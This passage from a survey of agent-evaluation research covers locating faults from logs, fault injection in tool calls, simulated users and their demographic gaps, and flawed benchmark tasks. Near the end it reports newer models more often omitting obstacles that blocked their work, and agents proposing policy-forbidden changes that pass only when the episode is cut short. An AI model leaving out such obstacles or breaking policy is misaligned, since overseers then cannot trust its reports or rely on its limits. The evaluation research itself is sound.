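Zhu and Pu's main experiment tested whether logs contain enough information to find a fault. They built automated workflows that must update one record, such as an order or a support ticket. In the faulty runs, one of nine components selects a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step retrieves the record and successfully updates it. A final check then detects the error.

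Given the full log, all five models detected faults almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 99.3. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the exact step where the fault began in 97.2% of faulty runs, but Qwen 3.7 Max found it in only 33.8%. The best results support the view that a strong judge with a good log can locate a fault.

Zhu and Pu then reduced the logs to the generic fields of OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, two common standards for recording what software does. Detection stayed at 99.5 or above, but no model found the origin in more than 0.5% of faulty runs. Nearly all the answers instead named the step where the wrong record changed. A company that logs only these fields would know that a run had failed but would usually blame the wrong step.

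To find out which information mattered, they removed parts of the log one at a time. This test used a subset of the runs, so the figures for the full log differ slightly from those above.

| Contents of the log | Origins found, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3% to 100% |
| Everything except what each component decided | 0% |
| Everything except the data linking references to records | 9.0% to 66.0% |
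| Everything except tool inputs, results and changes of state | 81.2% to 100% |
| Only who acted, what they decided, the data linking references to records, and what the final check observed | 86.1% to 100% |
| Only tool data, what the final check observed, and success or failure | 0% |

For these faults, the essential information was which component had chosen a reference, which reference it had chosen and which record that reference led to. Tool results and the final status showed the consequences. Four of the five models did at least as well without the tool data, so adding more to the log doesn't always help.

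This ranking of fields depends on the kind of fault. Zhu and Pu planted wrong decisions, so the record of decisions was bound to matter most. If a tool had returned the wrong booking date, the tool's result would have been essential. The difference between detecting and locating a fault seems to apply more generally. In a smaller test with another kind of planted fault, removing the decisions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success at finding the origin from 92% to 0%, but the model still detected faults with 96.7% accuracy.

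### When one log fits two causes

A log is a selection from what happened, so two different runs can produce the same one. Suppose an agent refunds $80 for an order that cost $50, and the log records tool calls but not their results. The lookup may have returned $80, or it may have returned $50 and the agent misread it. If g is the process that turns a run into a log, then

g(run A) = g(run B),

although the tool was at fault in A and the model in B. Any reader who relies only on the log must treat the two runs alike. If the reader always gives the same answer, it will be wrong about at least one of them.

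Zhu and Pu's faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in which component had made the wrong choice. Removing the decisions from the logs made each pair identical, so a consistent judge could have been right at most half the time. The models scored zero because they nearly always named the later step that looked up the reference.

Zhu and Pu instructed the models to say they couldn't tell when the evidence fitted more than one origin, as a careful judge should. Every model did so when the identical logs contained little information, but some named an origin when the logs contained more information that still didn't distinguish the two. The table shows how often this happened with the basic instruction and with an instruction to rule out other origins first.

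| Model | Basic instruction | Rule out other origins first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter instruction also made some models too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer in 34.0% of cases where the origin could be identified from the log, up from 24.3%. A team may accept these unanswered cases if a wrong diagnosis would send engineers to repair the wrong component. AgentRx lets its judge return "inconclusive", whereas the MCP-Atlas prompt requires a cause for every failure.

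Recording more information would make it possible to assign blame for the $80 refund, but some failures remain ambiguous even with a complete log. In the earlier example, an agent refunded 50 cents because the tool's description didn't mention that amounts were in cents. A clearer description would probably have prevented the error, but a more careful model might also have noticed the amount in the tool's reply and corrected it. The log can show both weaknesses but not which repair would have been enough. To find that out, someone has to make the repair and run the task again.

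## Assigning blame by changing one part and running again

An engineer who suspects that a bad tool description caused the 50-cent refund can rewrite the description and run the task again. Researchers who favour this approach treat a log as a source of suspects. To show that a suspect caused the failure, they change that one part, leave the others as they were and see whether the failure goes away. The effect of the change is

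Δ = P(success with the part changed) − P(success with the part unchanged).

These are probabilities because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran agents twice on the same tasks with working tools, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked. An agent that passes a task 60% of the time will still pass 60% of the time after a repair that does nothing. Even with 20 runs before a repair and 20 after it, a rise from 60% to 75% could easily be chance.

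It is also hard to hold everything else fixed in a conversation. A new model words its questions differently, so the simulated user gives different answers. The engineer can keep the simulated user's model and instruction the same, but not its replies.

### Planting errors at each stage of a tool call

Fault injection, which Mohammadi used to test judges, can also test agents. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed one stage of a tool call at a time. Each task is a single request that needs one call, with no further conversation, and the tools always return the same output for the same input. Seven models attempted 48 tasks without disturbances and with light, medium and heavy ones. The models averaged 97.9% on the undisturbed tasks.

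| Where the error enters | Example | Average success | Main label for the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | A weather tool gets an obscure internal name | 91.8% | Wrong tool (89.1%) |
| User's request | The user adds a contradictory condition | 77.3% | Wrong tool (89.9%) |
| Tool's result | The result lacks an important field | 45.5% | Incorrect argument (91.7%) |
| Runtime feedback | A timeout interrupts a partial result | 68.8% | Runtime failure (97.6%) |

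"Incorrect argument" also covers wrong values that the model took from a tool's result, which is why it dominates the third row.

A program assigns these labels in three steps:

1. It makes a series of checks in a fixed order, such as whether the model made a call, chose the right tool and entered the right values. The failed check gives the visible symptom.
2. It compares the symptom with the errors that the planted disturbance should cause directly, and with the later symptoms that those errors can produce.
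3. If the symptom is one of the later ones, the program works back to the earliest stage that fits and records that stage as the source.

For example, a model confused by an obscure name might pick the wrong tool and then enter arguments that suit that tool. The symptom is a wrong argument, but the program traces it to the choice of tool. An engineer who saw only the symptom might try to improve how the model fills in arguments, which wouldn't help.

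The program has information that an engineer reading a live log lacks, namely which kind of disturbance the researchers planted. People who labelled the source without seeing the program's answer agreed with it on 81.4% of 86 comparable cases.

Some failures are also labeled as the model's fault when the task was impossible. When a disturbance removed evidence from the tool's result, models succeeded only 14.2% of the time. A person could recover at least part of the answer in 41 of 60 such cases, but in only 7 of the 20 with the heaviest version of the disturbance. In the other 13, the needed information was gone, so "incorrect argument" describes what the model did but not why it failed.

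### Repairing the blamed stage

To test their labels, Zheng and colleagues checked whether correcting the output at the blamed stage would turn each of 98 failures into a success. It did in 71 cases (72.4%).

| Type of failure | Cases | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Only one error | 48 | 48 (100%) |
| One error that caused later symptoms | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Several independent errors | 22 | 0 |

The 48 recoveries in the top row are weak evidence about causes. A task counts as a success when every check passes, so if only one check fails, correcting it must produce a success. The middle row is more informative because the correction there also had to remove the later symptoms. The exercise appears to have rescored existing outputs without rerunning the models on the tasks.

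Recovery also varied with where the error entered. It was 100% for tool names and descriptions, 96.1% for tool results, 81.0% for requests and 0% for runtime feedback. Zheng and colleagues attribute the zero to a second stage of judgement that runtime tasks need and the repair didn't touch. After the model makes a call, it must decide whether the call succeeded, whether to retry, what kind of failure occurred and which result to keep.

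Their other figures support this explanation. The percentages imply 5, 21, 51 and 21 cases respectively, so none of the 21 runtime cases recovered, compared with 71 of the other 77 (92.2%). All 21 must therefore be among the 27 failures that the repair didn't fix. Only five of those 27 had a single source, so at least 16 runtime cases had several independent errors, and correcting just one of these errors could not have produced a success.

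But if the explanation is right, the runtime cases did not test the labels. The program blamed 97.6% of runtime failures on how the model handled the feedback. The model receives that feedback after the call, but the repair corrected an earlier stage. The zero therefore doesn't show that the labels were wrong, and the overall 72.4% mixes repairs at the blamed stage with repairs at other stages. A proper test would correct the model's judgement after the call in those 21 cases.

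The runtime labels also conflict with another of the paper's explanations. The symptom differed from the recorded source in 63.8% of runtime failures, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this mismatch to earlier mistakes in choosing tools or arguments. But such mistakes can have been the source of at most 2.4% of these failures, because the rest have a runtime label.

Zheng and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 mini in two smaller experiments with 30 tasks each. When they added a clear alias beside each disguised tool name, successes rose from 21 to 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the failures, though the alias only undid the deliberate disturbance.

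The other experiment disturbed the user's request, and most failures were labeled as errors in the choice of tool. The researchers told the model to reason step by step about its tool arguments, and successes stayed at 21. They take this as confirmation that the arguments weren't the source of the failures, but the instruction may have been too weak to fix faulty arguments. A repair aimed at the choice of tool would have tested the labels directly.

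### Tools that do nothing

Agents sometimes do worse with tools than without them. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by adding the parts of tool use one at a time. Their main test used school mathematics problems padded with distracting sentences, and the only tool was a calculator. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
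|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tools | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Prompt in the tool-calling format, no tools | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tools that do nothing | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working tools | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Working tools, one turn of calls | 47.7 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| Calculator that returns the correct final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |
| Working tools, distracting sentences removed | 52.5 | 79.7 | 76.0 |

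The top four rows form a chain. Moving from plain reasoning to the tool-calling format isolates the effect of the prompt's style. Adding tools that do nothing then shows the cost of making calls and reading replies, before any reply can help. Making the tools work shows what real results add. The three changes always add up to the whole difference. For Qwen3-4B,

−0.6 − 54.2 + 21.4 = −33.4 points.

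Qwen3-4B scored 21 points higher with a working calculator than with an inactive one, but 33 points lower than with plain reasoning. Only the full chain of comparisons shows that most of the damage appears when the agent starts making calls.

However, the 54-point loss may overstate how much a normal tool call hurts performance. A tool that does nothing is also broken, and the agent may get confused or give up when it receives no useful reply. The control therefore combines the burden of calling tools with the agent's poor response to a broken one, and some of the 21-point gain may come from removing that fault.

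The bottom three rows test specific possible causes. Removing the distracting sentences made little difference, so they weren't the main cause of the errors with tools. Having the calculator return the correct final answer raised Qwen3-4B's score by 37 points. GPT-4.1 mini still failed 17.8% of the problems in that condition, so an agent can fail to give the right answer even when a tool has returned it.

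Zhang and colleagues also traced individual failures to the earliest condition in the chain that the model got wrong. Qwen3-4B failed 1,198 problems with working tools. It had already failed 20.6% of them with plain reasoning, and it first failed another 58.7% with the inactive tools. In 700 of the logs, the agent had made too few calculations. The model had solved 80% of those problems without tools, which suggests that it could usually plan a long enough solution, though an engineer reading only the logs might have concluded otherwise. If a model's answers vary between runs, some of these individual attributions will be due to chance.

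The researchers then tried a repair by training a small program to decide, whenever the agent was about to answer, whether it should use the tool again first. On problems not used in training, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and asking it to reflect on each calculation brought the score to 74.9%. These gains support the diagnosis for Qwen3-4B. The support is weaker for the other two models, because the better version of the repair closed only 23% of Qwen3-32B's gap and 5% of GPT-4.1 mini's, although the researchers had traced about 76% and 70% of their failures, respectively, to tool use.

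Tools did much less harm on questions that required finding facts in several passages, where the gap between plain reasoning and working tools was at most 2.5 points. The 33-point loss shouldn't be assumed to apply to customer service either, because a model can often do school arithmetic without a calculator but can't know when a customer booked a flight without looking it up.

### Taking the user out of the conversation

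A customer-service agent can fail because it can't work out the solution or because it can't get the customer to carry it out. Barres and colleagues separated these causes in the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the customer has to operate a phone.

In the normal test, the agent and user share the work. In a version without a user, the agent receives a ticket describing the problem and controls the phone itself. In a third version, the user remains, but the agent receives the full list of tool calls that solve the task, including those the user must make.

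GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower with a user than without one, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of tasks in the normal test, so it would have passed about 52% without a user. On these figures, 18 of its 66 points of failure came from having to work through a user. The other 48 remained when it could do everything itself, so better conversation skills alone would not have made it reliable.

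The comparison changes more than the conversation, though. The ticket includes the criteria for success, which the agent doesn't receive in the normal test. Removing the simulated user also removes that user's mistakes. The 18 points therefore include the value of a clear description and any failures the user caused. Giving the agent the same ticket while keeping the user would separate these effects better.

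The list of correct calls helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, which suggests that working out the solution was a larger obstacle for o4-mini. Barres and colleagues also tried a more detailed policy document with steps for each kind of problem. It slightly helped both models in the normal test and in the version without a user, but it hurt them when they already had the list of calls. The effect of changing one part can therefore depend on the rest of the setup.

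### Breaking the tools on purpose

Kraishan broke tools during longer tasks to see what agents did next. The study used 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, with working simulations of systems such as travel booking, messaging and share trading. Six models completed 1,920 runs, some with working tools and the rest with one of four faults. Three of the faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth silently replaced a correct result with a plausible wrong one, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60%.

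Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally unless the tool had disappeared. The wrong values changed only what the agent read, not the underlying records. Kraishan left out runs in which the agent didn't call the affected tool and so the fault never occurred.

A language-model judge then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge saw one call, its result and the agent's next message, but not whether the researcher had planted a fault. Its decisions matched a person's in 85.9% of 92 cases. An agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as not noticing.

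| Fault | Treated result as a problem | Same final state as a run without faults | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value without an error message | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8% of those that returned a wrong value without one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded. Subtracting this rate, as paired discrimination does for judges, gives a sensitivity of 64.5 points for faults with a message and about half that, 32.0 points, for wrong values.

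The recovery column also has a baseline, since two runs without any fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. A recovery rate of about 60% is close to that baseline. Only the missing tool clearly changed the agents' final outcomes.

This doesn't make wrong values harmless, because the final records don't show whether the agent passed a wrong amount on to the customer.

Among runs with the same type of fault, agents that noticed the fault were more likely to recover. This link became weaker, and could be due to chance, when Kraishan also accounted for differences between models. Across all fault types, agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6% of runs) or not (55.7%), because they often missed wrong values, which rarely affected the final records, but noticed missing tools, which often did.

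In each of the study's three pairs of related models, one model reasons at length before acting. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their partners, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates didn't differ measurably, so a single success rate would have hidden both differences. Telling one pair of models to check every result did not measurably change how often they noticed faults.

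### Giving the agent a hint

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested whether agents fail because they can't solve the problem a fault creates or because they don't know what has gone wrong. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault: a tool's description no longer matches its behaviour, a call loses or changes its arguments on the way to the tool, the tool times out or crashes, its output changes format, or several sources conflict. Every task can still be solved, for example by retrying a call or checking another source.

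The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. After a first failed call, agents most often tried the same tool again, but models that retried more often were not consistently more accurate. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but not when a tool has started to expect a different field name.

Tian and colleagues then ran five models on a sample of 200 tasks in several ways:

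| Change from the test with faulty tools | Rise in success |
|---|---|
| Repair all the tools | About 35 to 50 points |
| After a failure, tell the agent what is wrong with the tools | 25.5 to 35.5 points |
| After a failure, allow ten more rounds without a hint | 3.5 to 11.5 points |

The extra rounds are a control. Giving an agent another attempt only when it has failed can never lower its score, so a rise after a hint might come from the extra attempt alone. But agents scored 24 to 32 percentage points higher with a hint than with extra rounds. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, reached 84.0% with a hint and 52.0% with extra rounds.

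This is strong evidence that agents could have solved many of these tasks if they had understood the fault. It doesn't show whether they missed the problem or noticed it and chose the wrong remedy, because a hint helps in both cases. Kraishan's separate measure of noticing could distinguish the two.

The faults caused much larger losses in ToolBench-X than in Kraishan's study. One likely reason is that ToolBench-X grades the final answer, which a wrong tool result can spoil directly. Another is that some of its faults persist until the agent works around them, whereas most of Kraishan's affected only one call.

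### Separate scores for the tool and the response

A broken tool and a poor response to it need different repairs, so they should have separate scores. Let q be the share of conversations in which a tool breaks, and h the share of those that the agent handles well. If the fault spoils every conversation the agent handles badly, tool faults spoil a share

q(1 − h)

of all conversations.

Suppose one company's tools break in 10% of conversations and its agent handles 90% of those faults well. Another company's tools break in 2% of conversations and its agent handles half of those faults well. Both companies have a combined failure rate of 1%, so you can't tell from that rate that the first should start by improving its tools and the second by improving its agent.

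The score for the response also needs more than one part, because an agent that can't complete a task can still report the problem honestly, as in the earlier example of the failed email service.

New models don't necessarily improve in every way. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The model is to blame for that omission, though not for the missing file itself.

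Changing the model made these omissions more common, while extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them. An engineer could reasonably blame either the model or the instructions, but the instructions are much easier to change.

### Dividing the credit between two repairs

When two changes affect the same failures, the share of an improvement that belongs to each can depend on which one comes first. Suppose a company replaces model A with model B and also repairs its tools. It tests all four combinations on the same tasks, with these invented results:

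| | Faulty tools | Repaired tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 40% | 70% |
| **Model B** | 65% | 75% |

Repairing the tools and changing the model together raise success from 40% to 75%, a gain of 35 points. Repairing the tools first raises success to 70%, so the tools are credited with 30 points and the new model with the remaining 5. Changing the model first raises success to 65%, so the model is credited with 25 points and the tools with 10. The tools therefore account for either 86% or 29% of the improvement, depending on which change comes first.

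Averaging over the two orders gives the tools

(30 + 10) / 2 = 20 points

and the model

(5 + 25) / 2 = 15 points,

which add up to 35. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. It treats every order of change as equally likely.

The order matters because the two gains overlap. The changes would add 30 and 25 points separately, but together they add only 35, which is 20 less than the sum. Those 20 points could be conversations that either change would fix. For example, model A may give up when a lookup fails, while model B tries another tool. Either repairing the lookup or replacing the model would then fix the conversation. The company can check this by comparing the four results for each task. The Shapley value splits the overlap equally, so it credits each change with 10 points less than the change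 would add alone.

The average is a fair way to divide credit, but it can mislead a company that is deciding what to repair next. Repairing the tools would add 30 points with model A, but only 10 if the company has already installed model B. The Shapley value is the average of these, 20 points, which is not the gain in either case, so a report that gives the Shapley value should also give the four success rates.

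Those rates are uncertain too. With 100 independent runs of each combination, the 95% margin of error on the tools' 20-point share would be about 9 points. The margin on the 20-point overlap would be about 18 points, so the company could barely tell whether the changes overlapped at all.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Testing two versions each of the model, tools, simulated user, task and harness would take 32 combinations, and the company could change the five parts in 120 different orders. Some combinations make no sense, such as a working calculator that the agent has no way to call. This is why Zhang and colleagues' chain follows a single order. A team can keep the work manageable by using the logs to choose the two or three parts most likely to be at fault and rerunning only the combinations that vary them.

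## When the simulated user, the task or the test set-up is at fault

If a task's answer key is wrong, rerunning the task with a new model or a repaired tool won't fix the problem. Faults in a test can also raise scores, for example when the simulated user volunteers a detail that the agent should have had to ask for. These faults are easy to miss because engineers have little reason to investigate an episode that passed.

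### Changing the model that plays the customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four different models as the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent scored almost 9 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer than when another model did. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been a more capable customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training. Either way, agents' scores are hard to compare if different models played their customers.

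People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. The researchers had already run each task five times with a simulated user, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The agent's success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with simulated users, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

Those averages are close partly because larger errors cancel out. To measure the errors at each level of difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

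E = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at that level. For American participants, E was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks it had never solved with a simulated user, but in only 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five.

The first of these gaps may come partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks with no successes were probably solvable. The second gap is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

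### Dialect and age

The agent did worse with some groups of people than with others. The table gives its success rates with American participants.

| Participants | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55 or over | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |

The overall gap of 11 points remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached almost 19 points in the oldest group, but that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with about 40 people in the other groups. The researchers recruited White speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the comparison can't fully separate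 dialect from other differences between the White and Black participants.

Success rates with participants aged 18 to 34 were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. These differences could be due to chance.

A test with one simulated customer gives a single score, which hides such gaps. The simulated users were also less accurate for some groups than for others, with a calibration error E of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

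The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault.

| Who was at fault | Failures with a simulated user (of 45) | Failures with a person (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 22 | 11 |
| The user alone | 18 | 28 |
| Agent and user together | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

Even with simulated users, the agent alone caused slightly fewer than half of the failures.

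These participants were playing a role from written instructions and could forget an item or misread a condition, so their high error rate doesn't mean that real customers cause most failures. A real customer who decides to keep the headphones after all hasn't made a mistake, because the correct result is whatever the customer now wants, as long as the policy allows it. For the same reason, the 45.2% success rate isn't a forecast for a live service.

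### Comparing 31 simulators with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering all 165 τ-bench tasks. It compares 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

They gave each simulator a score out of 100, the User-Sim Index, which averages six parts. Four of the parts describe behaviour. For each behaviour, the similarity between a simulator and people is

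100 · 2 · min(m, h) / (m + h),

where m is the simulator's rate and h is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. The other two parts compare the agent's success rates and the ratings that users gave the agent afterwards.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with 76.0. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

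| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Average** | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the 16.7-point gap, and the agent's success rates account for less than one point. A simulator can therefore write quite differently from a customer and still produce roughly the right pass rates, so a low index doesn't mean that a benchmark's scores are wrong.

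Other results do suggest that simulators make the test easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, reaching 77.8% with some.

One likely reason is that simulated customers give too much information at once. A person might start by asking for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulator often gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. The agent doesn't have to work out what is missing. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o.

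Simulated users are also more patient than people. When something goes wrong, a person may complain or demand that the agent waive a fee, while a simulated user tends to suggest another approach, such as looking up the account by email. GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1% of its turns as a simulated user, compared with 8.4% for people. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were more polite, using polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people.

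A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher on the index than the newer GPT-5.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people, so a bad simulator can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the instructions for their role.

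Changing the prompts given to simulated users has had mixed results. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, asking simulated users to be less polite reduced the calibration error for some groups. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on all the differences they had found and tried it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

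Human participants aren't a perfect reference for the agent's performance either. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it marked as passes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may come from faulty answer keys. But customers may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, so the τ-bench verdict was probably right in many of these cases.

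Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents' ranking changes, the team should not rely on the simulated result.

### Judging the user as well as the agent

Another remedy is to check the simulated user's conduct in every episode. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple test with 258 tasks involving photographs and screenshots, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the agent and the user separately. The user passes if it makes all its requests correctly, sounds natural, keeps its facts consistent with its instructions and sends the required images. The judge is prompted not to blame the user for the agent's errors or for deliberate mistakes that the task requires.

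The researchers compared both verdicts with human labels for 100 episodes. Three experts labelled the agent's conduct, but only one annotator labelled the user's.

| | Verdict on the agent | Verdict on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Majority of three experts | One annotator |
| Agreement | 86% | 77% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.709 | 0.142 |
| Failures caught | 54 of 56 | 4 of 10 |
| Good conduct wrongly failed | 12 of 44 | 17 of 90 |

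The judge's verdicts on the agent were nearly as reliable as the experts', who agreed with one another on 89% of episodes. Its verdicts on the simulated user were much less reliable. Only 4 of its 21 failing verdicts were right, and passing every user would have matched the annotator 90% of the time.

Ma and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that bad simulated users don't distort their results. They argue that the ranking of the agents was preserved when they removed the episodes in which the judge flagged a failed user, and it did stay almost the same, although two closely matched Qwen models changed places. But if the judge performed as it did on the labelled sample, most of the removed episodes had sound users, and more than half of the episodes with bad users remained.

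They also found that agents' success rates correlated with their users' success rates, at 0.81. They interpret this as bad agents confusing their users, for example by repeating themselves or ignoring a question. Bad users could produce the same correlation by making agents fail. Rerunning the failed episodes with a person as the customer would help separate the two explanations.

A single verdict on the user also leaves out the direction of the error. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, translated τ²-bench into Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino and Mandarin, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash label the errors in each conversation. For the user, the judge can choose among three levels:

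- A critical error that helped, such as revealing information that made the task too easy.
- A critical error that hindered, such as giving the agent a wrong detail or contradicting the instructions.
- A minor error that didn't affect the result.

The first kind can cause a false pass and the second a false fail, at least if the agent handled everything else properly. But the published results combine the two. In English, about 21% of conversations contained a critical user error, and GPT-5 mini passed about 66% of its runs. The agent's proper score would be about 45% if every one of those errors had turned a deserved failure into a pass, and about 87% if every one had turned a deserved pass into a failure. The proper score is probably well inside this range, but the combined error rate doesn't show whether the published score is too high or too low.

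The separate labels would also help in comparing languages. When only the conversation was in another language, the share of conversations with a critical error by the simulated user ranged from 22.2% to 28.1%. An agent's lower score in Thai or Filipino could therefore be partly due to the simulated user performing worse in that language.

A team can also vary the simulated user deliberately. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) separates the customer's task from the customer's personality in the prompt. The same task can then be run with an expert customer and a non-expert one, so any consistent difference in the agent's score comes from the customer. This needs no judge for the user, but it covers only the types of customer the designers thought to include.

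### Faulty tasks and the scores without them

Some failures come from the task rather than the conversation. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the 24 original airline tasks with known problems. In some, the answer key contains the wrong passenger details. In others, the key requires the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling, or to issue a travel certificate when the conditions for one haven't been met. Some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the requested action impossible.

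An error in the answer key can reverse the scores. For example, if the key includes cancelling a flight that the policy says cannot be cancelled, an agent that follows the policy fails and one that ignores it passes.

Princeton lists 13 agents on both versions of the test. Their average success rate is 44.4% on all 50 tasks and 62.0% on the 26 sound ones. The best agent on the sound tasks scored 83.1%, at least 24 points above its score on the full set, where no agent exceeded 58.8%. The weakest agent's score rose from 21.3% to 32.1%.

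These averages imply that the agents passed about a quarter of their runs on the faulty tasks but could repeat few of those passes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, count 25 faulty tasks instead of 24. Removing them raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents must have passed only about 2% of the faulty tasks five times in a row. A company relying on the original figure would have thought its agent about half as dependable as it was on sound tasks.

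Removing any group of tasks that agents usually fail will raise the average score, so a higher average doesn't show that the tasks were faulty. Evidence of faults comes from reading the tasks. Correcting tasks gives a clearer comparison than removing them, because they stay in the test. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected a test in which agents build data pipelines. With the corrections, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 66 of the 203 required data models correctly, up from 46. A second agent also reached 66, which suggests that the corrections didn't favor only the first.

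*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 38.4% in professional work. The audit was automated and may contain mistakes, but the pattern makes sense because a task with a complicated environment has more places for errors.

### Passes that nobody earned

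An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks without doing anything, because a correct refusal often leaves the database unchanged. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Four of the 13 agents on Princeton's list scored below 38% on the full set.

Cao and colleagues found a less obvious kind of accidental pass while reading the airline successes that their judge had flagged. Occasionally the simulated user put its stop marker, which ends the conversation, in the same message as its agreement to an action:

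1. The agent proposes a change that the policy forbids.
2. The customer agrees and ends the conversation in the same message.
3. The harness stops the episode before the agent can make the change.
4. The database is still correct, so the agent passes.

The agent was about to break the rule and passed only because it ran out of time. If the policy had allowed the change, the same cutoff would have made a good agent fail. The harness could prevent both errors by giving the agent one more turn after the customer agrees to an action.

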